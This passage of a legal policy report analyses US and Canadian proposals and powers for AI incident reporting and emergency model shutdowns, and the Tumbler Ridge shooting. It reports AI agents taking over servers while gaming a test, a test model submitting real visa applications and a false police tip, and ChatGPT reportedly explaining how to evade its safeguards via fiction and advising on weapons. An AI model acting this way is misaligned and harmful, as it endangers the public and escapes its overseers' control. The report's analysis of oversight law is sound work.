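This override is narrower than an earlier version but has no end date. The earlier version, a draft known as the Great American AI Act that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed passing that draft as it stood, but called a similar bill with narrower preemption (overriding of state law) and somewhat stronger federal powers an excellent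 first step. The July bill moved toward both narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. However, if the federal office proved weak, states could not return to their own reporting rules unless Congress changed the law again.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran also sponsors the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill whose text dates from June. It focuses on reporting and creates no power to shut a model down. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary could base this decision on what a model can do instead of the computing used to train it, which would cover an efficiently trained model that the FRONTIER Act misses.

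A developer would have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred. The list includes attempts by a model to deceive its operators, avoid safeguards, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. Even without an incident, a developer would have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws on a scale that threatens critical infrastructure. Under this rule, officials might have known in June which companies had models capable of an attack like July's.

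The bill has an unusually careful clause on near misses. A developer must report one if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or someone else's conduct prevented it. The clause does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm, which excludes many blocked attempts and focuses reporting on cases where the safeguards failed. Officials would lose some information about which attacks are becoming more common, but could collect it in periodic summaries.

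A seven-day deadline would have been slightly too slow in July, because a report on the server takeover would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face. Under the bill, Commerce must set a shorter deadline where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and the bill's usefulness in an emergency depends largely on how short that deadline is. OpenAI might also have claimed an exemption for behaviour that a test is designed to elicit. The claim would have been weak, because the exemption does not apply if the behaviour suggests that the model would act similarly after release, and OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit an attack on its own server.

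The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. After the July breach, members of Congress had to write to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. Early notice would let legislators question the agencies while evidence is fresh, though they could not stop an attack themselves.

The bill also contains a strong safe harbour. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and governments could not use it to regulate or penalise that company. Governments could still use it to respond to a danger, to check that the company had met its reporting duty, or to look for independent evidence of the same failure. This mostly follows the approach suggested earlier for the EU. But the ban on using reports to regulate the company goes too far. If three reports in a year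 described the same weakness, officials should be able to use them to require a repair.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill on Capitol Hill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

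The draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but would require a court to approve a shutdown. Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found such a risk. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the 72 hours start when the assessment ends, which could be long after the danger first appeared.

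| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Basis for an order | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from one of three causes |
| Scale of harm | None for three kinds of incident, and 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for the other | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as a prediction | The same prediction |
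| Ordinary court review | After the order | After a final order, up to 45 days later | Before the order |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He also fears that passing it would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a stronger law later. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft, and Anthropic agreed to revise it.

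Hashim's comparison with existing law is a serious objection, but part of it also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The draft would reportedly prevent other federal departments from suspending a model, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. The need to ask a judge first is a more important difference. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, sometimes the same day, but Commerce would first have to assemble enough evidence to persuade the judge. In the hospital example, this could easily take longer than the attack. Asking a judge first is much more reasonable before a planned release, when there may be weeks to decide.

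An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that reflect the framework the company published in June. Anthropic had called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) would allow Congress to override state law only on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks and related reports, and would not give companies immunity for following federal rules. The October draft would reportedly override state requirements on public disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations. This is roughly consistent with the June position if the federal law is strong, but critics deny that it is.

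There are good reasons for a narrow trigger, although the company did not give them in its brief statement. Shutting down a widely used model harms innocent users, including hospitals and emergency services that depend on it. An official with a vague power could also threaten a company over something unrelated to safety, and the company might give in without a formal order. And a developer that thinks any incident report might lead to a shutdown has a strong reason to report as little as possible. These arguments support a high threshold for stopping a whole model for months, but they are much weaker against a two-day order to suspend one account.

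### Waiting for harm or predicting it

A trigger based on deaths is easy to verify but comes too late. By the time ten patients have died because doctors could not open their records, the agent has probably been in the hospital's network for days. Economic damage takes even longer to establish, since victims may need weeks to work out what an attack has cost them. These figures can help officials decide how long a suspension should last or how large a fine should be, but officials should not have to wait for them before ordering a shutdown.

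Letting officials act on predicted harm allows them to act earlier but gives them wide discretion. The FRONTIER Act requires a "material" risk without saying how likely the harm has to be. One Secretary might act on a one-in-a-hundred chance of 50 deaths while another waited until the deaths were probable, and both could defend their decisions. In the July attack, Commerce could have argued that hundreds of agents loose in a company that supplies AI models to much of the industry might cause a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. Both arguments would have been plausible on 12 July, and neither side could have proved its case by the next morning.

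The Kill Switch Act's other three triggers avoid this problem because they depend on what a model has done. Investigators can establish from logs that an agent took over a server much more easily than they can estimate how many people it might hurt. But minor misbehaviour can meet the same definition as a dangerous attack. A better law would require stronger evidence for more severe orders. The short suspension suggested for California could be based on an observed event that the developer has not contained, such as an agent taking over a server. Stopping the whole model or extending the suspension would require evidence of a risk to many people and early review by a court.

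Congress could build such a law largely from existing bills. The FRONTIER Act only requires critical safety incidents to be reported, but its definition of those incidents could also determine when officials may issue the short order. Its emergency procedure could govern longer suspensions, with faster court review. The Kill Switch Act could supply the shutdown capability and the duty to preserve evidence, and the AI Incident Reporting Act could supply the safe harbour.

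### Where the bills stand

Apparently, none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee the day it was introduced, and the bill was still pending in September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act also remained proposals, and Anthropic's text was a draft under revision. On 19 November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy put forward an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which had not yet been introduced.

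In September, Semafor judged that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting in the Senate. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

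## Voluntary commitments and existing executive powers in the United States

While Congress considers its shutdown bills, federal officials who need a developer's help in an emergency can either rely on the company's promises or use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as supplying the armed forces or controlling exports.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because President Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services run many other companies' agents, did not sign the accord.

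The accord that Trump published on his social media site recommends four practices, which Deutscher (2026) lists in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and stop its models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both. None of these practices requires a company to tell the government about an incident, hand over records or suspend a model.

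The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some deadlines with the president's AI task force, and the White House announced them on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published commitments don't mention a test of whether a company can shut its models down.

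A company that ignores the accord faces no fine, and no agency can sue to enforce it, although Trump has called it "morally binding". The company might lose goodwill in Washington and perhaps government contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also bring a deception claim if the company told the public that an auditor was checking its controls when none was. Investors in a listed company could sue over a similar falsehood. These legal risks arise from false statements, so a cautious company can avoid them by promising very little.

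### Incident reports, from warnings to leniency

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this case and another in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

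The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not accept late reports or weak efforts to fix the problem, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not name a penalty. At their first formal meeting, on 15 October, they put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. They did not discuss any new law or rule at the meeting.

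The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider, so the server capture at OpenAI on 5 July would qualify. The agencies also invite reports of near misses, and ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and to strengthen controls before restarting a system. The definitions are better than California's, but companies can ignore them. They also exclude incidents caused mainly by hostile instructions, so coverage would depend, as under the Kill Switch Act, on a cause that nobody may know at first.

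By November the task force had recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog. Officials reportedly feared that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. The post relies on an unnamed official, and the White House has apparently not published the recommendation, so its exact terms are uncertain.

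Hoefer shares that fear, and it is reasonable because a candid report can become evidence against the company. But the recommendation would protect companies only from regulators, and only if each agency adopted it. It could not stop a customer's lawsuit or a state attorney general's investigation. A company would also need to know whether an incident reported during the 12 months stays protected afterward. If it doesn't, an agency could wait until the period ends to penalize the company. Each agency should publish a policy that protects any report made during the period and lists the penalties the agency will waive.

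### The Defense Production Act

Officials who cannot get answers voluntarily might turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act. Its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so responding to an attack on a hospital could qualify. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has reliable data. The Act sets no minimum time for a response, so an agency that had prepared its questions could in principle demand answers the same night.

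President Biden used this power for AI in 2023. His order built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, their safety test results and how they protected the models' weights. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. AGORA's entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct. The order is weak evidence that the power would be useful in an emergency, because quarterly reports about training would not have revealed an agent inside a hospital's network. It also left open whether a law about defence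 supplies can support permanent monitoring of an industry.

The Act's other main tool is the priority order, which makes a company accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. Under Commerce Department regulations, an emergency order can give a company as little as six hours to accept or refuse if a disaster has happened, or 12 if one is imminent. Agencies could use these orders to get technical help. After the July break-in, commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack records. A priority order could give an agency's responders priority access to a developer's security models and support engineers.

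A company may refuse a priority order under the Defense Production Act if the order is for a service it does not provide. An AI developer could reasonably say that it sells access to a model, not forensic investigations of hospital networks. A priority order also requires a company to do something for the government, so it is a poor way to make the company stop serving somebody else. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, but suspending a dangerous model has little to do with scarcity.

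Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would worry its executives. The Act also protects companies from liability for damage caused by obeying an order. An AI emergency law should copy this protection, since a developer that suspends a model may break contracts with thousands of customers.

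Most of the Act is temporary. Congress renewed it in 2018 until 30 September 2025, and its main powers have since depended on further extensions. The information power continues for two years after the rest of the Act lapses. A government that planned to rely on priority orders could find them unavailable in an emergency.

### Export controls

Export controls are faster. The Commerce Department can send a named company a letter that requires a licence for particular exports, and the requirement can take effect on receipt. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison.

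In June 2026, export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. The government can therefore already use them to interrupt a hosted model without a shutdown bill. But export controls are meant to restrict foreign access, so they would not naturally apply if a hospital and its attacker were both in the United States. A developer that could not distinguish foreign users from American ones might have to cut off everyone to comply.

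American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A badly drafted control could therefore keep some of the developer's engineers away from the model they were trying to repair. Export controls could not require the developer to explain what its agent had done or to help a victim recover.

There are few ways to challenge such a control because Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual procedures for public comment and judicial review. The exemption makes sense when an agency wants to stop a shipment to a foreign army, but it makes export controls a poor basis for suspending a product that millions of Americans use. An official could keep the suspension in place after the danger had passed without showing a judge the evidence.

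### Subpoenas and court orders

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Such demands can produce a much fuller record than a company's own report, but they usually take weeks or months. A company can ask the agency to narrow a demand, and if the company still refuses to answer, the agency has to go to court to enforce it.

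The FTC can also ask a federal judge for a temporary order to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. A judge can act within a day in an urgent case. But the agency needs reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or is about to, a weakness shared by the EU's interim measures.

Courts can sometimes require technical help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets them issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI install a device to record dialled numbers. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter, the burden was small, and the FBI could not do the job without the company's help. An order to preserve an agent's logs or suspend one account could meet the same test fairly easily.

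An order to write new software is harder to justify. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to create software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that this was an unreasonable burden and would endanger other customers. The government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court settled the question. Courts can also use the All Writs Act only in support of an existing case or warrant, which makes it better suited to a criminal investigation than to an AI agent that has gone wrong by itself.

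| Power | Can it work within hours? | Can it require technical help? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Only if the company chooses | No |
| Defense Production Act information demand | Possibly, with preparation | Answers, records and access |
| Defense Production Act priority order | Yes, if the Act's powers are in force | Yes, for services the company already provides |
| Export control | Yes | No |
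| FTC subpoena | Rarely | Documents and testimony |
| Court order under the All Writs Act | Yes, if a judge is available | Yes, if the burden is reasonable |

Only the export control and the court orders can readily stop a model from answering, and neither would suit every kind of attack. In July, a federal official could have combined several of these powers, but only after identifying OpenAI, because none of them requires a developer to report an incident without being asked.

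### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models on his terms or to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise government systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential and the other that it was dangerous. Anthropic still refused Hegseth's terms. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced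 that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both.

The courts reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The wording of the statutes may partly explain the different outcomes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person".

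The government has a serious argument. Elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer for how the country fights. A company that can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model might do so during a military operation because it disapproves, and an army could reasonably refuse to depend on a weapon that its manufacturer can switch off. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

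But this argument mainly supports buying from another supplier. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Barring a company from business with every military contractor is closer to a punishment than to the ordinary commercial risk of losing one contract. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the government may not end a contract in retaliation for protected speech, although it can still act for legitimate reasons. Judges therefore have to determine the government's actual reason, which may take months.

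The dispute somewhat supports the fear that officials would use an emergency power for other purposes. Hegseth threatened to use a law about defence supplies to settle an argument over contract terms, and a vague shutdown power would invite similar threats. Congress could require the written reasons and expiry dates that Perez recommends, and also forbid officials to use the power to win contract disputes or punish criticism.

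The appeals court's reasoning also creates a practical problem for AI emergency laws. A developer needs control of its model to suspend it during an attack, yet that control helped the Pentagon justify calling Anthropic a risk. The government could answer that it objects only to a private veto, and that a company could still keep a switch for public officials to order it to use. A law based on that distinction would have to specify when a developer may act on its own. It should at least protect a developer that suspends a model in good faith to contain an incident, including when the government is the customer.

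### Constitutional limits on reports

A company would have a weak argument that having to file a short, factual incident report violates its freedom of speech, which includes a right not to speak. Businesses routinely send regulators factual reports about accidents, taxes and pollution, and courts rarely treat these as forced speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court also allowed the government to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. However, incident reports are not advertisements, and the Court read this rule narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018).

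Laws that require a company to give opinions are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than laws that require it to report facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same year, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could cite both cases against a duty to judge whether its model has increased catastrophic risk. The state would answer that the danger of a cyberattack has nothing to do with controversial opinions. A duty to report facts, such as that an agent took over a server at a certain time, avoids most of this argument.

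Companies also cannot refuse to hand over records on the ground that the records might incriminate them. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that the privilege against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals. An engineer could still refuse to give self-incriminating testimony.

### Constitutional limits on inspection

Officials normally need a warrant to inspect business premises without consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down warrantless workplace safety inspections, but said officials could get a warrant without evidence of a crime. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses if the law limits when and how officials inspect. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and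 car scrapyards. AI development probably does not qualify yet, since most federal rules for it are still voluntary.

Outside those industries, a company must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before a neutral decision-maker. *Patel* concerned hotels that had to show police their guest registers on the spot. A law could satisfy this requirement during an attack by keeping a judge on call and requiring the company to preserve its logs until the judge rules.

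The Supreme Court recognised in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that urgent danger can justify an inspection without a warrant. Under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant, and investigators may stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. Once the emergency is over and they have left, they generally need a warrant to return. By analogy, officials without a warrant could examine a developer's live systems while an agent was still locking hospital records, but could not come back a month later to examine unrelated models. If the developer could safely send the same information in ten minutes, a court might doubt that officials needed to enter.

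### Constitutional limits on emergency orders

The Constitution does not always require a hearing before an emergency order. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately, with a chance of prompt review afterwards. The same reasoning would support suspending an AI model during an attack, but it offers less support for keeping the model off for weeks without a hearing.

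A developer could also argue that software is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, an appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects computer source code. But the law can still regulate what code does. An order to stop an agent from breaking into computers should be fairly easy to defend because it concerns the agent's effects. It would almost certainly be unconstitutional to order a developer to stop its model from criticising the government.

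The president also needs a legal basis for the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. Congress had considered and rejected such a power a few years earlier, which counted against him. A president who shut down a model without authority from a statute would face much the same objection, particularly if the shutdown bills had failed.

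Courts have also become less willing to find large new powers in old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency law from 1977 did not let the president impose tariffs. Courts might not apply such scrutiny to a two-day suspension of one account, but they probably would apply it to a general AI licensing system based on the Defense Production Act.

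A developer may obey an order of doubtful legality because refusing during an attack is dangerous and a lawsuit takes time. The shutdown would then happen immediately, though a court might rule months later that the government had no authority to order it. Congress could prevent this by granting the power by statute before an emergency.

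## Warning the police about dangerous users: the Tumbler Ridge case

A developer may also see signs that a user plans to kill without the help of an AI agent. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The American state laws on incident reports are little help in such a case, because they mainly cover how models behave.

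### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI gave its main official explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, two weeks after the shooting. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, says that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI's standard for referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company saw no "credible and imminent planning", so it banned the account but did not refer it to the police.

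The reviewers may have disagreed with that decision. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected this advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these claims, though OpenAI has confirmed that its staff considered a referral. If the claims are true, a better detector would not have helped, because the employees who read the conversations had already recognised the danger.

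After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, later reported that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. The magazine also reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had advised her on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

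OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The provincial government says the company asked it for the RCMP's contact details two days after the shooting. An agreed contact would have made that request unnecessary, and OpenAI promised one in O'Leary's letter. The company also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, and to review the thresholds its automated systems use.

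The most important change is to the standard for a referral. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without having mentioned a target, a method or a date, and O'Leary writes that it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. OpenAI has since published the same policy in *Our commitment to community safety*. But the letter dates some of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the shooting. If it did, rechecking old bans might have produced a warning in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for such a recheck in March, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

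### Canada's response

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in February and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices quickly. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new rules for online services, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The Logic's *Online harms regulator to police AI, social media platforms* says the rules would cover public chatbots that can "mimic human-like relationships", though the developer of a general-purpose assistant might dispute that this describes its product. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reported that companies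 would need crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number or calling the police, so the bill's value in a case like this one depends on what the protocols must include. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one. Bill C-34 had apparently not become law by early December.

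Officials who wanted the conversations themselves waited much longer. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and issued a binding order in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). OpenAI also refused the provincial government's request for the chat history.

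A judge in California ordered the release of most of the conversations on 3 December, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. She set the release for 8 December and withheld the advice on weapons and explosives. The order came almost ten months after the shooting. That delay is tolerable in a lawsuit, but if the shooter had had a living accomplice, the police would have needed the logs within hours.

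The judge was hearing lawsuits by survivors, victims' families, the province and the local school district. Families filed the first seven in April, and there were 41 by November. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them all. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn the police.

### Permission to warn in American law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids providers of communication services to disclose the contents of users' messages. However, a provider may give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not penalise a provider that stays silent in such an emergency.

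Providers have the same choice when officials contact them first. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. The number of requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The low disclosure figure means that police cannot count on getting data when they ask for it, but it does not show that OpenAI was obstructive, because some requests may have been fraudulent or too vague.

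The emergency exception fits Tumbler Ridge badly in two ways. As far as OpenAI knew, Van Rootselaar had given no date, so a cautious lawyer could have doubted that the danger required disclosure "without delay". The Act also defines a government agency as an American one, so a company that followed the wording strictly might have gone through the FBI to warn the RCMP. Congress could remove this second obstacle by adding foreign police to the exception.

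It is also uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, argues that it does, and that the police therefore need a warrant for users' prompts and the model's answers. The California judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to keep documents secret, so other courts may disagree. If the Act does not apply, OpenAI was freer to warn the police but still had no duty under the Act to do so.

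American law does require companies to report one kind of user crime, the sexual abuse of children, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. A company can usually recognise an illegal image, but a violent conversation may be a plan, a novel or a joke. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how a duty to report threats would work, but the use of a specialist body to filter reports before they reach the police is worth copying.

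### The duty to report in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, and "suspicion" is a lower standard than the one OpenAI used in 2025. If the article covers ChatGPT and the reviewers were as worried as the plaintiffs claim, OpenAI would probably have had to report Van Rootselaar had she lived in France.

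A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. There is a good argument that ChatGPT is a host, because it stores prompts, uploaded files and past conversations that users expect to find again later. OpenAI could answer that its main service is generating text and that storage is incidental. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under the Act lists ChatGPT Search as a covered service, but this does not establish whether ChatGPT is a host, because the Act also regulates search engines, and Article 18 applies only to hosts. Article 18 probably covers files and conversations that users store and share through a chatbot. It plausibly applies to private chats too, but this is unsettled, and the European Commission should publish guidance on it.

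The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. A company must report what it becomes aware of but does not have to read everyone's conversations to find it. This limits the intrusion on users' privacy.

### The duty to warn in medicine

In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. California later limited therapists' liability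 to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This answers an argument based on the statute, but is less convincing against the reasoning behind *Tarasoff*, that the therapist's relationship with the patient justified a duty to people outside it. The reviewers resembled the psychologist in one respect, because they had read alarming statements that nobody else was likely to see.

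Reviewers still differ greatly from therapists, because they see only text, while a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge how dangerous people are. The lack of an identifiable victim may be a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI's new criteria suggest that the account may have contained no clear target, and even a Californian therapist would probably not be liable if a patient made a threat against nobody in particular. If *Mother Jones* is right that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical help, the plaintiffs have a stronger argument, since courts are more willing to impose a duty on someone who has contributed to a danger.

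*Tarasoff* also casts some doubt on British Columbia's claim that one phone call could have prevented the shooting, because the psychologist in that case did call the police and his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. In Tumbler Ridge, the police would have had to find something they could act on and keep Van Rootselaar from getting a gun for almost eight months. A call would have improved the chances of preventing the shooting, but nobody can say by how much.

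### A calculation of false alarms

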